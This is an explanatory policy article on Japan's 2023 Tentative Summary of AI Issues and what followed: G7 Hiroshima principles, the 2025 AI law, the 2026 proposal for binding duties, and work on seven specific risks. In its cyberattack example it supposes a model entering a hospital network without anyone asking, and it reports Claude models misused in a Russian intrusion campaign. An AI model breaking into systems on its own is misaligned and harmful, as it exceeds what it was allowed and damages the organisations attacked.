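# Japan's May 2023 "Tentative Summary of AI Issues": what it expected, what it asked for and what followed

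## What the paper was and why it expected Japan to do well

The Tentative Summary of AI Issues is a Japanese policy paper on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or other content. The AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight outside experts advising Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government, adopted it on 26 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The members argued that the technology suited Japan and could help it grow again after some thirty years of missed chances. They also set out what the government should do about the risks of AI, its use and Japan's ability to build it. The full Japanese text, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), runs to 17 pages. The official English version, *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, is a much shorter outline.

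### How the paper came about

ChatGPT had a million users five days after its release, and in February 2023 Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party set up a project team on AI. The team held seven hearings and produced an April white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023). It wanted a new national AI strategy and a single command post for AI policy, and complained that officials had no plan to write an "AI Strategy 2023". It also thought Japan should examine binding law for the gravest dangers: serious human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democracy. The opposition Communist Party went further on the need for rules. In April, *Calls are growing in Japan for rulemaking on use of ChatGPT* (2023), in the party's newspaper Akahata, called rulemaking a political responsibility that the government should not leave to OpenAI.

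Officials from the relevant ministries began meeting as an AI Strategy Team on 24 April, under Kishida's adviser Hideki Murai. On 9 May Kishida told a group of young AI business leaders that he would add a council with outside experts. According to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023), he said that whether the government could keep up with the speed of the field was a big issue. The new council replaced an older AI Strategy Implementation Council.

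The Council first met two days later, for forty minutes. The agenda, the Cabinet Office's *AIを巡る主な論点*, had three headings: use, risks and development. Under use and development, officials asked directly whether Japan had fallen behind. Jiji Press's *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023) reported that Kishida told the ministries to work quickly enough for the results to enter the government's economic guidelines in June. The G7 summit in Hiroshima took place between the Council's two meetings, and the leaders there agreed to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks on rules for advanced AI.

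The second meeting, on 26 May, lasted an hour. Murai presented a draft that the officials' team had helped to prepare and had discussed four days earlier, and ministers and members commented on it. The members then stayed on without the ministers from 18:20 to 20:20, changed the wording and adopted the final version, according to the minutes, the AI Strategy Council's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). They finished fifteen days after the first meeting.

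| Member | Post in May 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo (chair) | Professor, University of Tokyo | Deep learning |
| Arisa Ema | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | AI ethics and society |
| Atsushi Okada | Lawyer, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto | Technology law |
| Yoshihiro Kawahara | Professor, University of Tokyo | Information engineering |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief executive, Sony Research | AI research in industry |
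| Yohei Sadoshima | President, Cork | Publishing and creators |
| Kunihiro Tanaka | President, Sakura Internet | Cloud services and data centres |
| Shinichi Yamaguchi | Associate professor, International University of Japan | Online disinformation |

Three of the eight had already helped with the party's white paper. Matsuo and Kitano spoke at its hearings, and Okada was in its working group. Some also had a stake in the industry. Matsuo stated in *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* (2024) that he had been an outside director of the technology investor SoftBank Group since 2019. Tanaka's company sells computing capacity, which the Council urged the government to support.

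### What standing it had

The Tentative Summary was not binding, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists it that way in its policy database (*Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, 2025). On its second page, the members presented it as their own view, as experts, at the end of May 2023. They hoped that officials would find it useful and that it would contribute to a wider debate. It would have force only if the government acted on it, and Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy, promised at the second meeting to write its content into policy documents.

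The Council kept AI Strategy 2022, the government's plan for spreading AI through society, and the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which cover matters such as human dignity, privacy, fairness and transparency. It added only what its members thought generative AI had changed, chiefly that anyone could now produce deceptive material and that use was exploding worldwide. This fell short of the new strategy that the ruling party's team had wanted, and it seems slightly at odds with the members' own statement that the moment called for a bold strategy. But it fits Japan's longer record. Hiroki Habuka, a former economy ministry official, said in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025) that Japan's approach had not changed dramatically since around 2016.

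The introduction contains most of the optimism. The members then set out three basic ideas: Japan should lead on international rules, deal with risks in order to encourage use, and involve many parties quickly and flexibly. The main part covers seven risks, the use of AI and the capacity to develop it. An annex describes the debates in other countries.

### The case for optimism

The Tentative Summary started from the forecast that generative AI might mark an epoch, as the combustion engine and the internet had, and would probably bring far greater change than either, though nobody yet knew in what form. The English outline includes the comparison but not the prediction of greater change. The comparison was common among Japanese experts that spring, and Kitano had made it to the ruling party's team in March.

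The "Tentative Summary of AI Issues" also drew on history. Japan took up the engine quickly, improved it and built a car industry that led the world, but it fell behind in the internet age because others decided faster and invested more. This account is roughly fair, but it gives little reason to expect AI to follow the example of the engine, since the reasons Japan fell behind on the internet had not gone away. In a written statement for the first meeting, Takaichi herself attributed the foreign lead in AI to quick decisions on large investments. One member warned at the meeting that a state project planned now would start a year or two later in a completely different situation. Science Japan's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023) explained that this delay arises because ministries ask for research money in the summer and start work the following year.

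The paper was right that Japan's working population is shrinking fast and that many firms in manufacturing, finance and medicine had made poor use of digital technology. The ruling party's team had figures for the second point: 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, against 44% of American ones, and Japan ranked 29th of 63 countries in a Swiss business school's table of digital competitiveness. The team saw these weaknesses as opportunities, reasoning that firms that had missed earlier waves of technology might now change all at once. But a shortage of workers shows that Japan needs AI, not that Japanese companies will supply it or that a firm that struggled with ordinary software will manage better with a chatbot.

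The members were less consistent about research. In the introduction they called Japan's level in technology extremely high and said it could compete on the world stage if it did so with confidence. Three pages later they conceded that Japan had built few large generative models, and claimed only that its technical level was broadly similar to that of countries other than the United States and China. The AI Strategy Council's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), meeting minutes that leave the experts' remarks unattributed, records one member saying that Japanese research and development was undeniably behind, and another regretting the country's thin presence at international conferences. One measure in the white paper supports them. Authors in Japan accounted for 1.5% of papers at a leading computer vision conference in 2022, against 45% for China and 21% for the United States. In June 2023 a science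 journalist wrote in 客观日本's *進む科学者集団の AI活用議論 政治家と科学者の対話・共創も* (2023) that people were calling Japan "one lap behind" in generative AI. Japan did have strengths, including face recognition, but the claim of an extremely high level reads more like encouragement than assessment.

Much therefore depended on whether a latecomer could still get in. The members thought one could, because developers were publishing models and code openly, and anyone with speed and skill could join the race, whatever their country or the size of their company. A member attending a conference in San Francisco had told the first meeting that open models were multiplying and that researchers were finding ways to match large models with smaller ones. But according to the officials' agenda for the same meeting, those with money build large models, data then collects around them, and the models grow larger still. An accompanying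 chart compared models by their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. The larger of the two Japanese companies' models on it had 13 billion, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion and Google's PaLM had 540 billion.

The two views are compatible if they concern different markets. A small company could build a service on someone else's model, such as the Council's example of a start-up's tool that summarises school notices for a parent with impaired sight. But the ruling party's team had found that most of its experts agreed Japan could not easily train a competitive leading model in the short term from its own resources. Shoji Watanabe took a similar view two years later in slides for a talk, *AIの現状と課題* (Watanabe, 2025). He wrote that Japan was struggling to compete on scale, but he saw possibilities in small, capable models and in specialised ones.

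The remaining premises are hopes about national character. The members passed on the view that the Japanese are well suited to writing good instructions for an AI, which takes ingenuity. They also said that people who grew up with friendly fictional robots such as Doraemon and Astro Boy already picture machines living alongside them, and called that picture an intangible asset. They offered no evidence that it affects what people buy or use, although one member had observed at the first meeting that Japanese reactions to ChatGPT were overwhelmingly favourable. Another was unsure that creativity would be an advantage, since the same tools might let foreign creators overtake Japanese ones.

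Later surveys give the robot premise little support. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *89% seek regulation of AI-generated misinformation in Japan* (2024) reported a postal poll from that spring in which 45% of respondents hoped that generative AI would help with labour shortages, while 89% wanted legal rules on the misinformation it creates. People can like robots and still want such rules, so the poll is inconclusive by itself. Use is a better test, and by October 2025 only 27% of Japanese respondents had tried AI services, compared with 81% in China and 69% in the United States, according to government figures in The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Aren’t AI risks being downplayed too much?* (2025). Watanabe listed Japanese caution among the reasons the country had fallen behind in development.

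### The risk of not using AI

Besides the usual dangers, the members asked officials to consider the risk of not using generative AI. They gave three reasons. A country that does not help develop the technology may be unable to understand its technical risks. If Japanese developers and service providers cannot compete, Japan will pay more to foreign suppliers for digital services, and those suppliers might one day cut it off. If companies and individuals hold back from using the technology, Japan's productivity will fall behind that of other countries.

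The first two reasons are about building AI, and the first makes development part of safety policy. At the first meeting, a member had argued that a country without its own large model would have to base its safety standards on observing models from the outside, and might get them wrong in ways that hold back business. The member wanted Japan to build at least one model the size of GPT-3 to study how such systems work.

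The idea implied that delay was itself harmful, which weakened the case for waiting until the dangers were clearer. Digital minister Taro Kono made the same point on 26 May, when he warned against becoming needlessly timid by looking only at risks. The members did not provide any way to weigh slower growth against harms such as the losses of people whom fraudsters deceive with a cloned voice. Those harms fall on different people, and a gain in national productivity does not compensate the victims. The Yomiuri's editorial writers made a related complaint in 2025, saying that a government that makes light of the risks will not win the public over to AI, however much it promotes the technology.

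### How to judge it

The Tentative Summary contains both forecasts and tasks, which have to be assessed differently. Some forecasts are simple to check, such as the expectation that technical progress would continue for a long time. The members declined to guess on other questions, such as whether one general system would dominate the market or specialised ones for medicine and law would remain competitive. The central claim, that Japan could compete, is hedged so heavily ("may", "has the potential") that no single result could refute it, so it has to be compared with what Japanese companies and researchers went on to build and sell. The warnings were conditional, so a growing digital deficit would be evidence that the members were right to worry and that Japan was not doing as well as they had hoped.

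The tasks are hard to assess because many ask the government only to "consider" something, which is easy to do, and few have a date. The text gives only two near deadlines, and the Council set neither. The education ministry had set its own target of producing guidelines on generative AI in schools before the summer, and the G7 leaders had set the end of 2023 for results from the Hiroshima AI Process. For most other items, the fairest test is whether the gap the members described has closed. For example, they wrote that the supply of computing power in Japan fell overwhelmingly short of demand. A new subsidy would show that the government had responded, but the task is done only if developers in Japan can get the computing power they need.

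## Making general rules for AI companies, in the G7 and at home

The members of the AI Strategy Council wanted "guardrails" for generative AI, partly so that companies and the public would feel able to use it. They set out the order in which companies, users and officials should deal with a risk, but did not draft any rules. The government largely kept to that order for three years, and began work on binding safety duties for AI companies only in the autumn of 2026.

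### The order for handling a risk

The Tentative Summary says that developers, providers and users should first assess the risks themselves and control them, by following laws and guidelines or by technical means. If existing laws or guidelines can deal with a risk that has begun to appear, officials should make those rules widely known and act quickly. If the rules may be inadequate, the government should consider a response, taking into account what other countries are doing. For risks that have not yet appeared, it should keep watch with the help of experts and take an active part in international discussions.

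The members wanted to rely on existing law first and add new rules only where it fell short. This approach is attractive because fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not the fraudster cloned a voice, and the police and courts already know the offence. The members warned against excessive regulation, but also against treating hard law and soft law as an either/or choice, so binding rules remained possible. Anyone proposing them had to show that existing law was inadequate. The members did not specify how inadequate it had to be, or who would decide.

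The members asked for more on transparency. They said developers and providers should disclose what data a model learns from, how they prepare it and how the model produces its answers. The government should consider pressing the main companies directly, revise its guidelines and draw on systems of outside certification and audit. Companies that take public money to develop AI should accept extra responsibility for explaining how they handle risk. The members also saw a weakness in relying on disclosure. When discussing personal data, they questioned whether anyone could confirm in practice that a company kept strictly to the rules. Audits are the usual way to check this, but the members asked officials only to use them as a reference.

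### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 met its deadline. On 30 October 2023 its leaders endorsed eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct. Under both documents, a developer should test a model for dangers before release, look for misuse afterwards, publish the model's abilities and limits, share information about incidents and protect the model from theft. In December the G7 added a wider framework, which extended the principles to providers and users where relevant.

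None of this is legally binding. To give the code some weight, the OECD opened a reporting system in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire on how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as NTT and NEC. The published answers come close to the disclosure the Council wanted, and the common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare. But reporting is voluntary, and no outside auditor checks the answers.

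Kishida launched a group of supporting countries in May 2024. It began with 49 countries and regions and later passed fifty, extending the process far beyond the G7. Joining requires little of a government, however, because it does not have to change its laws.

By late 2026 the process mattered mainly as a possible basis for binding rules. Anthropic's Japanese arm proposed that a company's Hiroshima report should count towards any legal duty to report in Japan, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The G7's digital ministers had turned to the safety of the most capable models, and their chair's statement left open the possibility of creating a high-level group of specialists, according to the same site's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

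### Guidelines, a safety institute and a law without penalties

At home the government began with non-binding guidance. The Council wanted the communications and economy ministries to revise their separate guidelines, and in April 2024 the ministries merged them into the AI Guidelines for Business. These address developers, providers and users separately, as Council members had suggested. Version 1.2, released in March 2026, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and "physical AI" such as robots. The vendor Timewell counted 42 pages of main text and 185 of annexes.

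The guidelines share the Council's view that caution has drawbacks. In an annex with examples of risk under more than twenty headings, the ministries wrote that a risk is no reason to immediately stop developing or using AI, and that companies should weigh it against the benefits. The guidelines cover agents in little depth. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026) cited communications ministry papers in which officials conceded that the new measures were basic and that adding them to older text had left them poorly organised. A working group has been reclassifying the risks since August 2026, and the ministries plan to publish the next version in late March 2027. Officials withheld their explanatory papers from the public at the group's first three meetings, although its rules make publication the norm, which is at odds with the Council's request that the government listen widely to citizens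 and businesses.

The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency, evaluates the safety of AI models. It could in time supply some of the outside checking that the Council had in mind. In December 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party still thought the institute needed drastic strengthening. A party committee's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) called for the world's developers to commission the institute to test their leading models before release. The institute would have to rely on other bodies for the time being and build up its own technical capacity later. The committee took Britain's institute as its benchmark, and Timewell reported that the government aimed to expand the Japanese institute towards the British one's 200 staff.

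The AI Strategy Council returned to the question of law with a study group, approving an interim report in December 2024 and publishing the finished version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the following February. The report kept the 2023 order of preference. According to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024), the experts wanted legal regulation only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily. They did think a law was appropriate to let the government seek information from companies in Japan and abroad in serious cases. Law.asia's *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan* explained that these inquiries were meant to cover serious violations of people's rights and cases where such violations were highly likely.

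Parliament passed Japan's AI law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) argued that Japan needed the law in addition to criminal and industry-specific laws, because the country lagged in AI and many people were anxious about the technology. The stated aim was to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Article 16 allows the government to gather information, analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has violated people's rights, and then give guidance or advice. This wording is narrower than the interim report's because it refers to violations that have already occurred.

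Japan's AI Promotion Act was a formal shift from guidelines to legislation, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* called significant, but it hardly changed companies' obligations. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) found that only one of the law's 28 articles, Article 7, was in substance addressed to companies. It requires them to cooperate with government policy, with no penalty if they do not. Baker McKenzie described the bill as a "fundamental law", which sets principles and tasks for the state. The nearest thing to a sanction was bad publicity, which Clifford Chance (2025) discussed as a possible "name and shame" approach. One Asia Lawyers Group still warned companies not to ignore the law, because official guidelines set out the conduct expected of them.

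The law also created a headquarters made up of the prime minister and every other minister, and required an AI Basic Plan. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026) records that four days earlier Takaichi, by then prime minister, had asked for a fuller version by the summer, with investment targets and institutional reforms. The Cabinet Office's draft, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, lists leadership in AI governance as one of four groups of measures, beside use, development and wider social change. The revised plan of 14 July 2026 committed the government to reviewing its rules continually, including the AI law itself, which had been in full force for less than a year.

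### How the order works for a dangerous model

A highly capable model that could help with a cyberattack is a good test of the 2023 order. Suppose a foreign company offers customers in Japan a model that can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them.

At the first step, the AI company tests its model, trains it to refuse harmful requests and watches for abuse. Japanese businesses that use the model decide what their staff may do with it. This may well work, since no company wants to be blamed for an attack. But the AI company also decides how much testing is enough, and if it judges badly, other people suffer most of the damage.

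If a customer gets round the safeguards and breaks into a hospital's network, the second step is to apply existing law to the customer. The members had listed computer fraud and the theft of login details among the offences that already covered crimes committed with AI. For cyberattacks, they asked the government to consider collecting examples and warning people about them, and suggested using AI to improve defences.

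Existing law covers the attacker but largely not the company that provides the model. The company did not break into anything, and laws for particular industries mostly govern how businesses use AI, not how developers build or test models. A general claim for damages might be possible, but no rule requires the company to make the model safe beforehand. The law covers even less if the model enters the network without anyone asking it to, because criminal law generally requires a person who intended the crime.

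The third step, considering a new response, had led to Article 16 by 2025. Under it, the government in this example can study the attack and advise the company, but only after the hospital has suffered harm, and the company may decline to help. According to 日本時事新聞, officials recorded in November 2026 that certain businesses had not cooperated with an inquiry under the article, but did not name the businesses or the inquiry.

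The fourth step, watching future risks, gives the government a reason to notice the danger earlier but no power to act on it. The danger had become real by September 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had been misused in a Russian intelligence campaign that broke into more than twenty organisations.

### The turn to binding rules

In October 2026 the government set up a working group to review the law. Its seven members include the lawyer Atsushi Okada, who had sat on the 2023 Council. The group reports to an expert panel on AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第３回）議事概要* (2025) shows that Okada attended the panel's December 2025 meeting with three other former Council members, Matsuo, Kawahara and Kitano. There is therefore considerable overlap between the people who had put existing law first and those now reconsidering it.

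At the group's first meeting, on 28 October, one member thought that the time might have come to require certain disclosures by law. Others worried that companies unsure whether a rule covered them would hold back, and did not want the AI law to take on every risk. 日本時事新聞 reported that officials answered on 11 November with a proposal that sorted cases by the model's capability and the type of risk:

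| | Specified serious risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI above a set level of capability** | Binding duties | Existing law and guidelines |
| **Other AI** | Existing law and guidelines | Existing law and guidelines |

The specified risks are cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or explosives, and unexpected behaviour by an AI that causes serious disruption. Existing law therefore still comes first in three of the four combinations. Officials wrote on 18 November that it was inappropriate to regulate AI development or use as such and that the policy of promoting AI did not need to change.

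Their outline that day would require providers of the most capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand information, recommend improvements and issue orders. It could penalize providers only for failing to report or defying the state, not simply for neglecting safety. This looks milder than what the government was considering a month earlier, when inews24's *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026) relayed a Yomiuri Shimbun report of possible fines for neglecting to prevent cyberattacks.

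A strategy panel presented the outline of a bill on 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) interpreted the rules as aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. A longer version of the agency's story, in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), mentioned reports of serious incidents and punishment for businesses that disobey orders. According to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which drew on Kyodo News, providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own. The duties would apply to services with a certain number of users in Japan, and ordinary users would face no penalties.

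In the hospital example, the provider would have to put safeguards in place before any attack and report a serious one afterwards. If the government found the safeguards inadequate, it could recommend changes, then order them, and finally seek a penalty. That would close much of the gap, but two problems would remain. First, when someone downloads a model and runs it privately, there may be no service provider to regulate, and the working group had raised the problem of downloadable models whose developer nobody can identify. The Council's hopes for Japanese latecomers rested partly on openly published models, so restricting those models would make those hopes harder to fulfil. Second, it is difficult to make a company obey an order if it has no staff or assets in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, told the group that rules that didn't reach foreign services would burden the domestic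 companies that complied.

Officials have not settled how capable a model must be for the rules to cover it. The European Union presumes that general-purpose models pose a systemic risk once their training takes 10^25 calculations, and California's law applies from 10^26. These thresholds are easy to apply, but one participant at the first meeting expected the computation needed for a given ability to fall over time, and wanted tests of ability as well. Such tests would need a strong AI Safety Institute, and the November outline proposes a larger role for it.

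The size of the penalties is also uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) lists a maximum fine of 100 million yen, about $628,000, and up to a year in prison, but the reports based on Jiji and Kyodo don't give these figures. If the figure for the fine is right, it is below California's maximum of $1 million and far below Europe's, which can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide sales. A large AI company could easily afford it, so public exposure or the loss of Japanese customers might matter more.

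The companies disagreed about binding rules. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including a risk report every six months. Google urged the government to avoid rigid rules and any duties before release, and wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. A company that already has to satisfy California and the EU loses little from similar rules in Japan, which makes Anthropic's position less surprising. Anthropic asked for one evaluation and one report that would be valid in every country.

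The government has been loosening other laws at the same time. Members of its regulatory reform council argued in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026) that modernising rules for AI should include adding or tightening them where the risk called for it. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026), another panel began work on 24 November on how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and who is responsible when an AI agent makes a contract. Recommendations on removing barriers to AI and self-driving vehicles should follow around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The Council's order did not really address the fact that existing law can be too strict for AI as well as too weak.

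### Whether Japan waited too long

There is a reasonable case for having waited. In May 2023 the members admitted that neither experts nor officials knew more than anyone else about such a new field. A law written then might have covered the chatbots of the day but not AI agents. Waiting let Japan compare the European and Californian thresholds before choosing its own, and gave companies time to get used to a common form of reporting through the OECD. The government also learned from voluntary inquiries that some companies would not cooperate, and it used the law's review clause to propose something stronger little more than a year after the law took full effect.

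The case against the lighter approach is that the danger was already known. The members had warned in 2023 that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and help people obtain instructions for making weapons, and the ruling party's team had already raised the question of binding law. The lighter approach also did little to reassure people, which was one purpose of the guardrails. Baker McKenzie cited government material from before the 2025 law in which only 13% of Japanese people felt safe using AI under existing law.

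The delay in setting binding rules is easier to defend for safety measures than for duties to provide information. Nobody in 2023 could have said with much confidence which safeguards a company should build into a model three years later. But the government didn't need to know that to require companies to report serious incidents and answer official questions. Such a duty would have helped it find out where existing law was failing, which the Council's order required it to do. The experts had seen the need by December 2024, and the 2025 law was the obvious place for a binding duty. Parliament passed the law without one, and the government had not submitted the amending bill by the beginning of December 2026.

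## The seven risks and what was done about each

While the government held back from general rules for AI companies, ministries and regulators worked on the seven specific risks listed in the AI Strategy Council's Tentative Summary. For crime, disinformation and copyright, the Tentative Summary named laws that already applied. For the rest, it mostly asked officials to gather information or write guidance. Officials did best on tasks they could finish by producing a document, as with schools and copyright.

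| Risk | What the members feared | Law or body they relied on | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Providers profile users from their chats; models reveal details about people | Disclosure by companies | Consider how companies should handle data; check providers' practices |
| Crime | Convincing fraud; easy instructions for making weapons and drugs | Criminal Code; laws on hacking, weapons and drugs | Consider more if these fall short; research on blocking harmful answers |
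| Disinformation | Fake images, profiles and posts that distort elections | Offences such as defamation and obstruction of business | Consider more if these fall short; detection tools |
| Cyberattacks | Emails that filters miss; attacks planned by AI; attacks on AI itself | None named | Collect examples and warn people; use AI in defence |
| Schools | AI-written homework; weaker creativity | Education ministry | Guidelines before the summer; more teaching about AI if needed |
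| Copyright | More infringements than creators can pursue | Copyright law | Explain the law; settle unclear points with experts |
| Job losses | Cuts in clerical, creative and professional work | None named | Collect research; consider retraining |

### Personal data

People tell a chatbot more than they type into a search engine. The members worried that a provider could study the conversations and use them for advertising without the user realising. They also expected models to learn personal details from public web pages and repeat them.

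In June 2023, a week after the Council's summary, Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, warned businesses and public bodies to follow the data protection law when they used generative AI, as the Council's interim report of February 2025 noted. It also sent OpenAI a notice telling it not to collect sensitive information, such as medical histories, without consent, and to explain in Japanese what it used personal data for. The Commission applied existing law quickly, but this did not resolve the Council members' doubt about whether outsiders could confirm that a company followed the rules.

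On 26 May a member asked whether the data protection law was too rigid in some places and too weak in others. The commission considered AI in its 2024 review of the law. In early 2025 it proposed dropping the consent requirement when companies share data only to produce statistics, a category that can include AI development. That would help developers, but it would do little for someone worried about what a chatbot company does with their conversations.

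### Crime

The members were thinking of crimes such as the "it's me" scam, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. A cloned voice makes the caller more believable. The members expected the police and courts to handle such crimes under existing offences, and to some extent they have. The interim report gave three examples: one offender put celebrities' faces on sexual videos, another made a computer virus with generative AI, and a third invented a female character to cheat people out of money. In a virus case, the Tokyo District Court gave a man a suspended prison sentence in October 2024.

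Prosecutors therefore did not need a new offence for these cases. But the police still had to find the offenders, and a ring that runs cloned-voice calls from abroad is difficult to reach under any law. Existing law on dangerous information, like that on cyberattacks, covers the offender but largely not the AI company. The members noted that such information was easier to get from a chatbot than from a search engine, and harder to delete. They asked only for research on suppressing harmful answers, so prevention depended on the companies.

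### Disinformation

Days before the Council's second meeting, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had briefly moved American share prices. A member told the meeting that a major Indian television station had reported it as real. The members wrote that AI had "democratised" disinformation, because anyone could now produce a convincing fake.

The offences they relied on mostly protect a particular victim, such as a politician who has been defamed or a company whose business was disrupted by a false rumour. A fake picture of a disaster may mislead the public without defaming anyone or disrupting a business. During a typhoon in September 2022, someone posted AI-generated images of flooding in Shizuoka that could have misled residents and rescuers.

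Compulsory labels are one way to deal with such pictures. According to the AI Strategy Council's minutes, a member doubted that a duty to mark content "made with AI" would work, since fakes are hard to detect and the rule might just drive them underground. The member also expected human and AI work to become so mixed that nobody could trace which was which. Fraudsters would indeed ignore the duty, but the objection is weaker for the large companies that supply most of the tools, because they can add a mark automatically. Another member wanted platforms to label content themselves and share detection tools with fact-checkers and the media. The 2025 interim report noted that some countries had made certain labels compulsory, but recommended only that Japan keep watching them. It also called watermarks and records of a file's origin important.

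The main legal change was the Information Distribution Platform Act, which took effect in April 2025. It requires the largest social media companies to publish their rules for removing posts and to decide on removal requests, generally within seven days. The interim report listed the Act as covering content that violates someone's rights, so it has the same limitation as the criminal offences.

Its deadline is also long for an election. The official campaign for the lower house lasts only twelve days, and if a candidate asks a platform to remove a fake video of them taking a bribe, the platform may take seven days to decide. A separate rule protects platforms from liability if they remove such a post after giving the person who posted it two days to object, but it doesn't oblige them to remove it.

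Recent elections suggest that detecting AI content would solve only part of the problem. In the Hyogo governor's election of November 2024, false and unverified claims spread through ordinary social media posts and videos, and a detector of AI-made images can't catch a person lying on camera. At the May 2023 meeting, Sanae Takaichi described a system in Taiwan in which officials, companies and experts corrected false news within two hours. Such a system would help against falsehoods whether or not they were made with AI, but the members did not ask for one in the final text. The government still counted deepfakes among the serious risks in its AI plan of July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが消費者の判断に与える影響、事前の対策を* (2026).

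### Cyberattacks

The Council's request on cyberattacks was modest, and Parliament went well beyond it in May 2025 by passing a law on "active cyber defence". The law allows the government to analyse communications data for signs of an attack, and the police and Self-Defense Forces to enter and disable an attacker's server. The Council's request had little to do with this, because the government had already promised such powers in its security strategy of December 2022. The law may help to stop attacks, but it doesn't regulate the assistance AI models give to attackers.

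### Schools

The education ministry more or less met its target of publishing guidelines before the summer of 2023. It published its provisional guidelines, *初等中等教育段階における生成AIの利用に関する暫定的なガイドライン* (2023), on 4 July, after summer had begun but before the long school holiday, when pupils would take their assignments home.

Officials called this document version 1.0 and expected to revise it quickly. They explained that generative AI was already spreading among pupils and teachers, so the state had to offer some view even though the technology was at an early stage. They advised particular caution in primary schools and listed handing in a chatbot's text as one's own work among the improper uses. That answered the Council's worry about homework in principle, but it didn't give teachers a reliable way to tell who had written an essay.

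A review panel began work in July 2024, and the education ministry (MEXT) published the second version, *Guideline for the Use of Generative AI in Elementary and Secondary Education* (2024), on 26 December. In its notice to schools (文部科学省, 2024), the ministry said that the provisional version had mainly helped them decide whether to use text-generating chatbots. The new version dealt more with how to use AI. The ministry's summary, *初等中等教育段階における生成AIの利活用に関するガイドライン(Ver. 2.0)【概要】* (2025), told schools to treat AI as a potentially useful tool, check that it served the lesson's purpose and leave the final judgement to a person. It also encouraged teachers to use AI for their own paperwork, partly so that they would know its faults. The Tokushima prefectural education board told its teachers in *生成ＡＩ利用に関するＦＡＱ* (2025) that the revision had added separate checklists for staff and pupils and practical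 ways to reduce risks such as bias and privacy breaches.

The ministry has also named pilot schools for every fiscal year from 2023 to 2026, according to 文部科学省's *令和7年度 生成AIパイロット校一覧* (2026). The Council's other request, to review what children learn about AI, has moved more slowly because it depends on revising the national curriculum. Media Innovation's *文科省、次期学習指導要領にAI活用を初明記* (2026) reported that a draft curriculum from August 2026 mentioned the use of AI for the first time. The draft would phase in new teaching on information and technology, including how to check whether something online is true or biased, starting with primary schools in fiscal 2030, after children who entered in April 2023 will have left.

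The concern that AI would weaken pupils' creativity is harder to address with guidelines. In October 2026, more than three years after the Council raised it, officials were still working out how to test for it. 日本時事新聞 reported that month that the government's AI Safety Institute was adding education to its evaluation work. The institute's list of risks from generative AI in schools included emotional dependence and "metacognitive laziness", roughly the habit of letting the tool think for you.

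### Copyright

Japan gives AI developers unusual freedom to train on other people's work. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which dates from a 2018 revision, lets anyone use a work without permission for "information analysis", which means extracting and comparing elements of a large body of material. This includes training an AI model. The government reasoned that such use would not greatly affect the market for the works.

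Two lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, Yo Ota and Masaya Sasaki, compared Japan's copyright exception with foreign law in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* (2025). Britain, the European Union and Singapore all limit their exceptions to material that the user can lawfully access, and Britain also excludes commercial use. Japan sets no such condition, so Article 30-4 seems to cover articles taken from behind a paywall, and even pirated copies. One Japanese scholar has called his country a "machine learning paradise". In the United States, the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* accepted training on books as fair use, but not the download of more than seven million pirated books for a permanent, general-purpose library.

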